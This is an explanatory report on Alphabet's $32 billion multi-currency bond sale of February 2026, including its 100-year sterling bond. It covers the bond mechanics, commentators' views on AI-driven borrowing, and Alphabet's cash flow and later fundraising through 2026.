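# Alphabet's $32 billion bond sale of February 2026 and its 100-year bond

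## What Alphabet sold on 9 and 10 February 2026, and how a bond sale works

Alphabet Inc., the parent company of Google, earns most of its revenue from advertising, and in recent years it has spent a growing share of its money on chips and data centres for artificial intelligence. On Monday 9 and Tuesday 10 February 2026 it borrowed a little under $31.5 billion by selling seventeen bonds in US dollars, pounds sterling and Swiss francs. The shortest fall due in 2029 and the longest, a £1 billion bond, in 2126. No technology company had sold a 100-year bond since Motorola in 1997, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI* (2026).

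Large technology companies had for years paid for new investments with cash from their businesses. Kachwala (2026), in *Alphabet sells bonds worth $20 billion to fund AI spending*, a Reuters report on the dollar part of the deal, described the borrowing as a move away from that practice and said the shift worried some investors because the payoff from AI was still small compared with the spending on it.

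### The sequence

On Wednesday 4 February Alphabet reported its 2025 results and held a conference call with analysts. According to the company's transcript, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), the chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, forecast capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, roughly double the $91.4 billion spent in 2025. (Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly servers, chips and data centres.) Ashkenazi said the money would buy computing capacity for Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, for Google's own products and for its cloud customers, and would fund some investment in ventures outside Google. About 60% would go on servers and the rest on data centres and networking equipment. Nobody on the call mentioned a bond sale, but when an analyst asked how Alphabet decides how much to invest, Ashkenazi said it wanted to keep "a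 very healthy financial position" while investing.

The dollar sale came the following Monday. MNI's *PIPELINE* (2026), a running list of new bond deals, listed it as launched at $20 billion by 18:11. Alphabet's law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, wrote the same day in *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) that the company might also borrow in sterling and francs if market conditions allowed. That afternoon, London time, Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Tech’s First 100-Year Bond Since Dot-Com Era* (2026) had already reported the plan for a 100-year bond, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

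On Tuesday Alphabet sold £5.5 billion of sterling bonds, the 100-year one among them, and 3.055 billion francs (CHF) of Swiss bonds.

| Sale | Agreed | Amount | In dollars | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollars, seven bonds | 9 February | $20 billion | $20 billion | 13 February |
| Sterling, five bonds | 10 February | £5.5 billion | about $7.5 billion | 13 February |
| Swiss francs, five bonds | 10 February | CHF 3.055 billion | about $4 billion | about 3 March |

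The total depends slightly on the exchange rates used. The pound averaged $1.3579 in February, according to FRED's *U.S. Dollars to U.K. Pound Sterling Spot Exchange Rate* (2026), a series of Federal Reserve data, which makes the sterling bonds worth $7.47 billion. The franc stood at $1.301 on 13 February, according to YCharts' *Swiss Franc to US Dollar Exchange Rate* (2026), which makes the Swiss bonds worth $3.97 billion. With the $20 billion in dollar bonds, the total is $31.44 billion. The "almost $32 billion" in Bloomberg's headline, which most later coverage repeats, is the same amount rounded up. In its first-quarter results, Alphabet (2026) put the net proceeds at $31.1 billion, about 1% less than the total. Bank fees and small discounts on the price usually produce a gap of about that size.

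Alphabet agreed the sales in less than 24 hours, the time Bloomberg also gave for raising the money, but the cash arrived later. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, confirmed that the dollar and sterling sales closed on Friday 13 February, when buyers paid and received their bonds. The lawyers' second announcement, Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Record Inaugural £5.5 Billion and CHF 3.055 Billion Bonds Issuances* (2026), gave a closing date of around 3 March for the franc sale. None of the three sales depended on the others going through.

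### Coupon, yield and spread

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell to someone else. Suppose a company sells a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a coupon of 5%, which means the bond pays a fixed 5% of its face value in interest each year. The buyer pays $1,000, receives $50 a year, and gets the $1,000 back at the end of the tenth year.

The coupon never changes, but the price does, because holders trade the bond among themselves. Investors therefore talk mostly about the yield, which is the yearly return a buyer earns at a given price by holding the bond until the company repays it. At a price of $1,000, the yield on this bond is 5%. If investors want 6% from a loan like this soon after the sale, nobody will pay $1,000 for $50 a year when they can get $60 elsewhere, so the price drops to about $926. A buyer at that price collects the same $50 a year plus a gain of $74 at the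 end, which together give a yield of 6%. The price of any bond falls when its yield rises.

Part of any company's yield is what a lender could earn from a government bond with next to no risk of default. The rest is the spread, the extra yield a company's bond pays over a government bond in the same currency. If a company pays 5% to borrow for ten years and the US government pays 4.4%, the spread is 0.6 percentage points. Traders count spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this one is 60 basis points. Alphabet's ten-year dollar bond had a spread of 63 basis points, according to MNI's list. For sterling bonds, traders measure the spread against gilts, which are UK government bonds.

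The yield in the example can rise from 5% to 6% in two ways. The government's yield might rise from 4.4% to 5.4% while the spread stays at 60 basis points, or the spread might widen to 160 basis points while the government's yield stays at 4.4%. The bond loses $74 in value either way, but only in the second case have lenders asked for more compensation to hold the company's bond instead of the government's. A fall in the price of an Alphabet bond often reflects a general rise in interest rates rather than a change in how lenders see Alphabet.

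### How the banks sell it

A company can sell bonds in a day because it does most of the paperwork in advance. Alphabet had registered a general prospectus with the US regulator in April 2025. For each sale off this "shelf", it only had to add a supplement with that sale's terms. The franc bonds, which it did not offer in the United States, had their own Swiss document. Alphabet's *Preliminary Prospectus Supplement* (2026) for the sterling bonds was written before the terms were set, so it leaves blank the amounts, the coupons and the last two digits of each maturity year. Four of the years begin with "20", and the 100-year bond's begins with "21".

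Banks then find the buyers. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan helped run all three of Alphabet's sales, with different partners in each currency. The banks invite bids, record them in an order book, and use the book to judge how much the company can borrow and at what spread. A large deal normally comes in several tranches, which are separate bonds with their own maturities and coupons, because an insurer with pensions to pay in 2060 needs a longer bond than a fund that wants its money back in three years. Once the banks and the company settle the size and spread of each tranche, they "price" the deal, which fixes the coupon and the exact price. The banks buy the bonds from the company for slightly less than investors pay and keep the difference as their fee.

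Buyers receive their bonds a few days after pricing. Alphabet set delivery of the sterling bonds for the third London business day after pricing. The minimum purchase was £100,000, and Alphabet aimed the bonds at professional investors, so members of the British public could not simply put in an order.

### What a buyer has a claim on

These are senior unsecured bonds of Alphabet Inc. "Unsecured" means that no particular asset backs them. If Alphabet went bankrupt, lenders with a claim on specific assets would be repaid from those assets first, and the bondholders would share what remained with the other unsecured creditors. "Senior" means that the bondholders would be repaid before any subordinated lenders, with shareholders last. Alphabet told buyers that Alphabet Inc. itself had no secured debt at the end of 2025, so no secured lenders ranked ahead of the bondholders at that point.

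Alphabet Inc. is a holding company. Google and the other subsidiaries do most of the business, and they have not guaranteed the bonds. Google's creditors, including its suppliers, are therefore paid from Google's assets first, and bondholders can claim only what is left for the parent. This mattered little in practice in February, because the subsidiaries had no long-term debt and about $2.5 billion of finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like loans). But Alphabet also disclosed $58.5 billion of future payments on leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centres. Where Google or another subsidiary is the tenant, those landlords will rank ahead of the bondholders too.

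Lenders to weaker companies usually insist on covenants, which are promises that limit what the borrower may do later. Alphabet made very few. It may borrow without limit, including secured debt that would rank ahead of these bonds. It may pay out any amount to shareholders, and it need not maintain a minimum level of cash or income. Alphabet would not have to buy the bonds back if another company took control of it. These terms are probably acceptable to someone lending for three years, who has a fair idea of what Alphabet will look like in 2029, but they are riskier for someone lending until 2126, because the company will eventually be run by people who have not yet been born.

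The holder gets an unconditional promise to pay. Under the form of the 2029 sterling bond, which Alphabet filed with its notice of 13 February, a majority of holders can agree to many changes in the terms, but nobody can postpone a holder's repayment or cut the interest without that holder's consent. Alphabet may repay early, but until a month before the bond falls due it would have to pay the face value or the present value of all the remaining payments, whichever is greater. The remaining payments are discounted at the gilt yield plus 10 basis points, so Alphabet would gain little by repaying just because interest rates had dropped.

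### The credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts on time. When Alphabet sold the bonds, Moody's rated it Aa2 and S&P rated it AA+, both with a stable outlook, meaning that neither agency was leaning towards a change. Aa2 is two steps below Moody's top mark and AA+ is one step below S&P's. Moody's rating was therefore one notch lower, although Fintool, a vendor of financial data, called the two equivalent.

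Fintool also quoted S&P as saying that Alphabet could add over $200 billion of net debt before the agency would consider a downgrade. S&P's threshold was net debt equal to about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Net debt is debt minus cash. A bond sale adds both, so it raises net debt only once the company spends the money. On S&P's figures, Alphabet could have spent all the money from the February sale and used less than a sixth of the $200 billion.

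A credit rating measures only the risk that the borrower fails to pay. It doesn't show whether the bond's price is good, and the holder of a AA+ bond can still lose a lot of money if interest rates rise.

### What the money is for

Alphabet said it would use the money from all three sales for "general corporate purposes, which may include the repayment of outstanding debt". Companies routinely use this or very similar wording in bond prospectuses, and it allows almost any use of the money. Alphabet did not mention artificial intelligence in this statement or promise buyers that it would spend any of the money on data centres.

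The evidence linking the sale to AI is press reports and timing. Kachwala wrote that Alphabet was borrowing to fund its AI infrastructure, and Bloomberg gave the same explanation in its headline. Both reports cited the previous week's spending forecast. That is decent evidence, since a company that plans to spend about $90 billion more in a year has an evident use for cash. The timing is weaker evidence. Companies commonly wait until they have published results before they sell bonds, because buyers want current accounts. Alphabet had filed its annual report on 5 February, so a sale on the 9th would have been unremarkable whatever the forecast.

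No one can trace the money either, because it went into the same accounts as the advertising revenue. In the quarter when it arrived, Alphabet's operations brought in more cash than the company used for capital expenditure, and acquisitions took another $33.6 billion. It is equally fair to say that the bonds paid for servers or that they paid for the acquisitions. Alphabet's clearest statement on the point came in June, when it was selling new shares and told investors that it planned to fund its investments, overwhelmingly in technical infrastructure, from operating cash flow, "debt issuances" and the share sale (Alphabet, 2026).

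## Three views of the borrowing

Some commentators saw the February sale as a strong company borrowing sensibly while lenders were eager. Others saw it as a sign that enthusiasm for AI had gone too far. People who manage money for insurers and pension funds mostly talked about their need for very long bonds, which few companies sell.

### Sound funding by a strong company

The fullest case for the sale came from Marcus Ashworth, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, in an article of 10 February republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Ashworth pointed to Alphabet's very high credit rating, its cash of more than $125 billion and its market value of almost $4 trillion. Such a company borrows cheaply, and Ashworth expected Alphabet's investments to earn far more than the interest would cost. For example, a company that borrows $1 billion at 5% to build a data centre that earns 12% pays $50 million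 a year in interest and keeps $70 million.

That sum depends on the 12%, which nobody could know in February, but Alphabet had some grounds for optimism. On the results call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said he expected demand for computing capacity to exceed supply all year. Alphabet also reported a Google Cloud backlog of $240 billion, which is work that customers have signed up for but not yet received.

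The long maturities protect Alphabet from having to borrow again at a bad moment. Money borrowed for three years falls due in 2029, and if AI has gone out of favour by then, lenders may charge much more interest to replace it. GlobalCapital's *What Alphabet's 100 year bond tells us about the credit cycle* (2026), an editorial in a trade publication, pointed out that a 100-year loan puts this risk beyond any realistic horizon. Alphabet can also easily afford the 100-year bond. The bond's coupon is 6.125%, according to The Daily Economy's *Why Do Investors Keep Buying Century Bonds?*, so Alphabet owes £61.25 million a year in interest, or about $83 million. In 2025 the company's operations brought in that much cash every four and a half hours. In Global Finance's *Alphabet Taps Debt Markets With 100-Year Issuance*, Bruno Schneller, managing partner of Erlen Capital Management, called Alphabet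 "one of the few corporates that can credibly issue at that tenor" (maturity).

Ashworth saw a further advantage in selling many maturities in several currencies. Investors can then see what Alphabet pays to borrow for three years or for forty, and can trade its bonds easily. Lenders usually accept a slightly lower yield on such bonds, so each sale may make the next one cheaper. Spreading the sales also avoids swamping any one market. Abdullahi (2026), in *Alphabet Launches Rare 100-Year Bond to Fund Massive AI Push*, reported that Gordon Kerr, a strategist at the rating agency KBRA, thought Alphabet was trying to reach every possible type of lender.

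Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, told Global Finance that Alphabet may also expect inflation to shrink the real value of its repayment. At 2% annual inflation, £1 billion in 2126 would buy what about £138 million buys now, and at 3% the figure is about £52 million. But lenders ask for a coupon high enough to cover the inflation they expect, so Alphabet gains only if inflation turns out higher than that. It could just as well turn out lower, and companies that sold century bonds in the 1990s went on paying high coupons while interest rates fell for decades.

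### A warning of excess

Alex Ralph, who co-manages a bond fund at Nedgroup Investments, gave Bloomberg two reasons for avoiding the 100-year bond. One was that investors should not lend to most companies for a century, "especially not one subject to an ever-changing landscape". The other was that 100-year bonds have "a habit of calling the top of a market".

Song Jin Lee, a credit strategist at HSBC, told Bloomberg that the technology sector would still be there in a hundred years but "the relative pecking order is quite unpredictable". This uncertainty matters more to a lender than to a shareholder. Someone who owns shares in every large technology company can withstand several failures, because the winners may grow many times over and make up for the losses. Someone who lends to all of them gets only the coupon and the face value from the winners, which doesn't make up for the losses on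 the companies that fail.

Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, cited Motorola as an example. Slashdot's *Google Lines Up 100-Year Sterling Bond Sale* (2026) reproduced his post, which said Motorola sold a century bond in 1997, "the last year Motorola was considered a big deal". Motorola was then among the 25 largest American companies by market value and revenue. Nokia overtook it in mobile phones a year later, and Burry put its current rank by market value at 232nd.

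It's a good story about shareholders, and a less good one about lenders. A bondholder doesn't need the borrower to stay famous, only to keep paying, and about half of Motorola's $300 million bond is still outstanding, by Ashworth's account. Similarly, GlobalCapital cited an estimate from the accountants EY that the average company in the S&P 500 share index lasts 15 years, but companies often drop out because a rival buys them or because they have shrunk, and their bonds can go on paying. (Some do fail outright. The retailer J.C. Penney went bankrupt 23 years after selling its own 100-year bond.)

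A buyer mainly needs to forecast Alphabet's next 50 years, because money due after that is worth very little today. At a yield of 6.125%, the payments of the first 50 years account for about 95% of the bond's price, and the final repayment in 2126 for about a quarter of one percent. The forecast is still difficult, since 50 years is almost twice as long as Google has existed. A buyer who plans to sell in ten years must also consider how lenders will view Alphabet in 2036, which may be harder to predict.

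GlobalCapital linked 100-year bonds to market tops by reasoning that a borrower can sell one only when lenders are unusually confident or unusually hungry for yield, and that lenders tend to be both late in a boom. On this account, the bond is a symptom of the boom and doesn't cause the fall that follows. Buyers' incentives may make the problem worse. GlobalCapital recalled that when Austria sold a century bond, a senior banker complained that buyers were hoping for a quick price rise and knew they would not be around for the consequences. Bill Blain of Wind Shift Capital told CNBC that Alphabet's deal looked "a bit like a signal of a top", according to a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange.

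A single century bond is weak evidence that a market peak is near, because such bonds are issued so often. S&P counted around 360 bonds of 100 years or longer over the past 40 years, or about nine a year, according to City AM's *Will Alphabet’s century bond start a new trend?*. At that rate, a century bond will come shortly before almost any market peak, and before many uneventful years too. A cluster of them might be stronger evidence. But in the record year, 1997, there were some 40, and technology shares kept rising until March 2000, so an investor who sold in response would have missed most of the boom.

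The comparison with the 2010s is also loose. Many buyers then accepted 100-year bonds because interest rates were close to zero and they were desperate for income, whereas Alphabet's buyers got about 6%. The warning is stronger if it means that lenders in February 2026 charged companies too little extra interest over government debt. GlobalCapital described these spreads as at record lows or at levels last seen before the 2008 crisis.

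### Why insurers and pension funds want long bonds

Insurers and pension funds promise to pay people decades from now, and the amount they need to set aside today depends on interest rates. A fund that owes £1 million in 40 years needs £142,000 now if it can earn 5% a year, but £208,000 if it can earn only 4%. If rates fell from 5% to 4%, a fund holding £142,000 in cash would be £66,000 short. Had it held long bonds instead, their rise in price would have made up at least part of the shortfall.

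When rates rise, the bonds lose value, but so do the fund's pension promises, so a loss that would alarm an ordinary investor may leave the fund about as well off as before. The bond doesn't protect the fund against trouble at Alphabet, though. If lenders lost faith in the company, the bond would lose value while the pensions would cost just as much.

Nick Hayes, a head of fixed income allocation at AXA IM, spoke for this side of the market in City AM's *Google’s 100-year bond ‘plays into’ AI bubble fears*. He called sterling the "go-to asset class for long-dated credit" and noted that bids for Alphabet's sterling bonds, about £30 billion, exceeded companies' total sales of senior sterling bonds in 2025. Nuwan Goonetilleke, head of capital markets at Phoenix Group, a British pensions and insurance company, agreed with the sceptics that 100 years is far beyond "any realistic forecasting horizon",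 but he expected other large technology companies to follow with similar deals. City AM did not report whether either firm had bought the bond.

Ashworth thought reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, might have asked for the 100-year bond in advance, because EU rules let them hold less capital against such assets. He also described how a portfolio manager might use the bond to reach, for example, an average duration of 12. Duration is the approximate percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. Bonds of 20 to 50 years can provide a duration of 12, but they are often hard to trade. The manager could instead put half the money into ten-year bonds with a duration of 8 and half into a century bond with a duration of 16, so that at least half the holding would be easy to sell.

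Other buyers had reasons unrelated to pensions or their opinion of Alphabet. Clients often judge a fund manager against an index of all the bonds in a market, and £5.5 billion of new bonds immediately makes up a noticeable part of the sterling index. An unnamed City trader told City AM that "you need to own a portion of it" or fall out of line with everyone else. The Daily Economy suggested that some buyers regarded the inflation of the early 2020s as a one-off and expected yields to fall, which would make a fixed 6% look generous. It said they were probably wrong, and blamed "collective bond market amnesia".

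### How far the views are compatible

Much of the praise and criticism is compatible, because a deal can be good for the borrower and poor for the lender. On a £1 billion bond, each tenth of a percentage point of yield is worth £1 million a year, which either Alphabet saves or the bondholders receive. In Axios' *Google and Big Tech are on a borrowing spree to fund AI* (2026), John Atkins of the data firm PitchBook said that Alphabet "paid very, very skinny spreads", which was a compliment to Alphabet's finance department but could also be a warning to the bonds' buyers. GlobalCapital made both points in one article, saying that century bonds might be "smart funding for an issuer" while expressing concern about the market that buys them.

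Lale Akoner, global market analyst at the trading platform eToro, is hard to put in any camp for the same reason. She said in MoneyWeek's *Alphabet 'is planning a 100-year bond'* that investors were treating the big AI companies "less like cyclical tech names and more like long-term infrastructure". That could be praise or alarm, depending on whether the investors are right. She also said that borrowing for so long helps Alphabet pass some of the uncertainty about AI on to its lenders. That is good for Alphabet, but the lenders should charge for the added risk.

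Both the borrower and the lender can benefit from the bond. A pension fund may accept a thin spread because the bond steadies its finances, much as a householder pays more for fire insurance than they would expect to lose to fire on average. An insurer can therefore be right to buy the bond even if Ralph is right to refuse it for a fund with no pensions to pay.

### Where they really disagree

Ashworth and the sceptics disagree about whether Alphabet needed the money. Ashworth's case is strongest if the company borrowed because terms were good, since it could then stop when they got worse. The sceptics' case is stronger if spending had outgrown the cash coming in, because Alphabet would then have to accept whatever terms lenders set. Alphabet forecast capital expenditure of up to $185 billion for 2026, more than the $164.7 billion its operations brought in during 2025. In August it borrowed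 another $25 billion at higher yields and said it would borrow in the US market twice a year (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). That looks less like waiting for good terms, although a company can borrow on a schedule without being short of cash.

People also read the demand differently. Bids for the 100-year bond came to almost ten times the amount on sale. Ashworth saw "what appears to be huge demand", though he expected the banks to place most of the bond with long-term holders rather than share it among all the bidders. Greg Venizelos, a strategist at the wealth manager St James's Place, told City AM that demand looked "solid rather than exceptional", because the bond was not trading at a notable premium afterwards. His reasoning is sound. If investors had meant the nine-tenths of bids that went unmet, they should have bought the bond after the sale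 and pushed its price up.

Whether the bond was well priced depends on whether its spread paid lenders enough for the risk. The size of the spread varies with the gilt used for comparison. Ashworth gave 120 basis points over the gilt due in 2073, and City AM gave 70 over the 30-year gilt. According to The Daily Economy, spreads so low meant either "incredible creditworthiness" or "devastating mispricing". By July the bond had fallen below 90% of its face value, according to TMTPost's Chinese news report *Alphabet百年债首次跌破面值九成，超大规模云服务商债券信用利差走阔*, but higher interest rates alone could have caused that.

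The last dispute is about whether the borrowing affects other borrowers. Akoner thought that a steady increase in bonds from big technology companies "could gradually put pressure on spreads", so that companies with nothing to do with AI might also pay more to borrow. In February, Richard Carter, head of fixed income research at the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot, saw "very little sign of any indigestion" among highly rated corporate bonds. But in December, weak demand forced the parties to a bond deal linked to Alphabet to reconsider, according to *Wackelt der KI-Boom?* (2026), a German news report.

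## Why a company with $127 billion in cash borrowed, and how it has paid for AI since

At the end of 2025 Alphabet held $126.8 billion in cash and in securities it could sell quickly, about four times what it borrowed six weeks later. It could have spent some of that money instead of borrowing and paid no interest. Whether it needed the bonds depends on how much of its cash it was willing to spend.

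### The accounts at the end of 2025

Alphabet's operations generated $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, according to the results it published on 4 February 2026. Capital expenditure used $91.4 billion of that, leaving $73.3 billion in free cash flow. A company with positive free cash flow can pay for its equipment without outside money and have cash left for shareholders, acquisitions or savings.

Alphabet used nearly all of what was left. It spent $45.7 billion buying back its own shares, $10 billion on dividends, and $14.2 billion on payments connected with employees' share awards, mostly tax. Only $3.3 billion remained, yet Alphabet's cash and securities grew by $31.2 billion over the year. Most of the difference came from borrowing. Alphabet took in $64.6 billion from new debt and repaid $32.4 billion of old debt, so its net borrowing was about $32 billion.

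Debt on this scale was new for Alphabet. Its long-term debt was only $10.9 billion at the end of 2024. Bond sales in May 2025 helped lift the figure to $23.6 billion by the end of June, and it was $21.6 billion at the end of September, according to Zacks, an investment research firm. In November Alphabet sold more bonds, for $24.8 billion after costs, and it finished the year owing $46.5 billion. The February sale was its third round of borrowing in nine months, and each round was larger than the last.

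### Whether the 2026 plan required borrowing

The table below compares Alphabet's February spending forecast with its 2025 cash flow. It assumes that operating cash flow stays the same in 2026, that capital expenditure is $180 billion, the midpoint of the $175 billion to $185 billion forecast, and that Alphabet stops buying back shares.

| Billions of dollars, rounded | 2025, actual | 2026, as it looked in February |
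|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 164.7 | 164.7 |
| Capital expenditure | −91.4 | −180.0 |
| Free cash flow | 73.3 | −15.3 |
| Payments on employees' share awards | −14.2 | −14.2 |
| Dividends | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| Share buybacks | −45.7 | 0 |
| Surplus or shortfall | 3.3 | −39.5 |

On these assumptions, Alphabet would have run about $40 billion short. It could have covered that from its cash and securities without selling any bonds, and still had $87 billion at the end of the year. The assumption of flat income is also pessimistic, since cash from operations grew 31% in 2025 and 13% in the first nine months of 2026. With 13% growth over the whole year, the shortfall drops to about $18 billion.

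Alphabet had other uses for its cash, though. Acquisitions cost it $33.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and purchases of that size take months to arrange, so the company almost certainly knew in February that it would have to pay for them. Buybacks at the 2025 pace would have taken another $45.7 billion. If Alphabet had paid for both and its income had not grown, its $126.8 billion in cash would have shrunk to about $8 billion by December.

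Alphabet could therefore pay for the year's servers without borrowing, but it needed outside money to also complete its acquisitions and keep buying back its own shares. It ended up borrowing and still bought back no shares in the first nine months of 2026. Buybacks at the 2025 pace would have used about $34 billion, slightly more than the February bonds raised. These figures fit Ashworth's view that Alphabet borrowed by choice in February better than the sceptics' view that it had run out of alternatives.

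### Reasons to borrow with cash in the bank

The most obvious reason is safety. Alphabet's cash and securities would have covered nearly 17 months of capital expenditure at the 2025 rate, but only eight and a half months at the rate it forecast for 2026. A company that has signed contracts for chips and buildings must keep paying for them in a bad year for advertising, when lenders also tend to be least generous. Borrowing early costs relatively little and avoids having to borrow then. Alphabet earned $1.2 billion of interest in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 4% a year on what it held. If it borrows $1 billion at 5% and invests it in securities that pay 4%, it pays $50 million a year and receives $40 million, a net cost of $10 million.

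Tax is another reason, because American companies can deduct interest from their taxable profit. Alphabet pays £61.25 million a year in interest on the 100-year bond. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the deduction saves it about £12.9 million, which lowers the cost to £48.4 million, or 4.84% of the amount borrowed instead of 6.125%.

The deduction doesn't make borrowing cheaper than spending cash, since Alphabet also pays tax on the interest its cash earns. It makes borrowing cheaper than selling shares, because a company pays dividends out of profits that have already borne tax. In June, for instance, Alphabet sold preferred stock that pays a dividend of 6.25%. A bond would have to pay about 7.9% to cost the company as much after tax. (The comparison flatters debt a little, because Alphabet must eventually repay a bond in cash, while this preferred stock turns into ordinary shares.)

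Ordinary shares can look cheaper than either, since Alphabet's dividend in the second quarter was only 22 cents a share. But buyers of new shares own part of all future profits, so shares will be the most expensive way to raise money if Alphabet's AI investments do as well as it hopes. They will be the cheapest if the investments fail, because shareholders can't demand their money back. A bond costs the same in both cases, so a company confident in its plans should prefer to borrow.

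### How spending overtook the cash coming in

Alphabet soon planned to spend more than it had forecast in February. By July the forecast was $180 billion to $190 billion, and that month the company raised it to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.8 billion on average, according to S&P Global (2026). Ashkenazi attributed the increase to faster delivery of computing capacity and kept to the new range in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Returns to Euro Bond Market With Seven-Part Offering* (2026). Alphabet expects to spend more in 2027 as well, though some of that year's spending may have moved into 2026 if suppliers were simply delivering early. The company has promised details with its next annual results, and Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, gave an expected figure of $300 billion.

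| Billions of dollars, rounded | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.6 |
| January to March 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| July to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since Google listed its shares in 2004. It fell further in the third quarter, although analysts had expected Alphabet to come close to breaking even, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet raises $6 billion in Canadian bond offering* (2026).

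Capital expenditure was only part of the reason free cash flow turned negative. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, found that working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the third quarter. Working capital is roughly the money tied up in unsold goods and unpaid customer bills, less what the business owes its suppliers. Without that effect, operations would have brought in $59.7 billion, about $8 billion more than the quarter's capital expenditure.

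One large item was inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September. Alphabet didn't explain the increase in its results, but it now sells complete computer systems built around its own AI chips (TPUs), so it probably has a lot of unsold or undelivered hardware. Some of this cash should come back when customers pay, but if TPU sales keep growing, Alphabet will have to put the money into more stock.

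The last quarter of 2026 will probably be worse for free cash flow. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, which leaves between $63 billion and $73 billion for the final three months if it keeps to its forecast. Even if operations bring in as much as they did in the last quarter of 2025, free cash flow would be between −$11 billion and −$21 billion for the quarter, and between −$15 billion and −$25 billion for the year. The table of February's plan gave −$15.3 billion, so investors could have worked out about how bad the year would be before buying the bonds. Operations brought in more than the table assumed, but higher spending used up the extra cash.

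### Where the new money went in the first half

Free cash flow turned negative only in the second quarter, and over the first half of the year cash from operations still exceeded capital expenditure by $4.3 billion. Even so, Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its second-quarter report to the US regulator, shows that the company raised about $51 billion from debt after repayments and $49.6 billion from selling shares and preferred stock. Outside investors also put $3.8 billion into some of its subsidiaries.

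Alphabet spent $33.7 billion of this on acquisitions and about $20 billion on stakes in companies whose shares do not trade publicly. Another $17.3 billion went to dividends and payments on employees' share awards, and about $35 billion went into cash and securities. Until the end of June, the outside money mostly paid for acquisitions and stakes or was held in reserve, while Google's existing businesses paid for the servers. This division is only a matter of accounting, since Alphabet pooled all the money.

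Alphabet saved less of the money it raised than its balance sheet suggests. Its cash and securities almost doubled in six months, from $126.8 billion to $242.5 billion, but net purchases explain only about $10 billion of the $90 billion rise in securities. The other $80 billion or so must have come from stakes that Alphabet already owned, which rose in value or became tradable. Such stakes are a less dependable reserve than cash. In the third quarter Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings, which Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quoted, connected with its stake in the rocket company SpaceX. Alphabet could sell these shares to pay for servers, but selling tens of billions of dollars' worth quickly would push the price down, and it would owe tax on the gains.

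Still, Alphabet held far more in cash and securities at the end of June than the $98.2 billion it owed in long-term debt. Even without the $80 billion, the difference was more than $60 billion.

### What Alphabet has raised since February

Alphabet returned to the bond market in May, August and November, and in June it sold shares. The table gives the amounts.

| 2026 | What Alphabet sold | Amount | In US dollars |
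|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May (closing) | Euro bonds | €9 billion | about $20 billion for the three May sales together |
| 11 May (closing) | Canadian dollar bonds | C$8.5 billion | included above |
| 21 May (closing) | Yen bonds | ¥576.5 billion | included above |
| 4 and 5 June (closing) | Shares and convertible preferred stock | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| From 1 June | Shares sold gradually on the stock market | up to $40 billion | $12.4 billion by the end of September |
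| August | US dollar bonds | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| August | Australian dollar bonds | A$5.5 billion | about $3.8 billion |
| Early November | Euro bonds | €6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 12 November | Hong Kong dollar bonds | HK$16 billion | about $2 billion |
| 12 November | Singapore dollar bonds | S$2.28 billion | about $1.8 billion |
| 19 November | Canadian dollar bonds | C$6 billion | $4.2 billion |

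Two of the May totals in Alphabet's notices don't match the individual bonds listed there. In the first notice, Alphabet gave a total of C$9.5 billion for the Canadian bonds, but the four it listed add up to C$8.5 billion. In the second, it gave ¥576.9 billion for the yen bonds, but the seven it listed add up to ¥576.5 billion, the figure its lawyers also used. The table uses the sums of the individual bonds.

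The May sales were worth an estimated $20 billion. This is the $35.8 billion of foreign-currency bonds that Alphabet issued in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes, minus the sterling, Swiss and Australian bonds.

AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026) lists the August sales, and dpa-AFX's *Alphabet Launches EUR6 Bln Bond Sale Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) gives the dollar value of the November euro bonds. The Hong Kong and Singapore amounts are those at launch, taken from the Chinese news report *Alphabet发行160亿港元及22.8亿新元债券* (东方财富网, 2026). The Canadian sale of 19 November was the latest as of early December.

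Alphabet sold roughly $95 billion of bonds in total between February and November, about three times the amount of the February sale. It also raised about $62 billion from shares and preferred stock, coincidentally almost the same amount it had spent buying back its own shares in 2024 ($62.2 billion).

### The June share sale

On 1 June Alphabet (2026) announced plans to raise $80 billion by selling shares, this time naming AI infrastructure and computing as the purpose. Demand allowed it to increase the total to $84.75 billion when it set the price. The banks then used their options to buy more shares, bringing the total to $90 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026).

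The $90 billion included $20.7 billion of ordinary shares sold to the public, $10 billion of ordinary shares sold directly to Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment group, and $19.3 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock. Holders of the preferred stock receive a fixed dividend for a time, and then their stock automatically converts into ordinary shares. Alphabet spent $1 billion of the proceeds on capped calls, which are options that partly protect existing shareholders from having their stakes diluted by the conversion.

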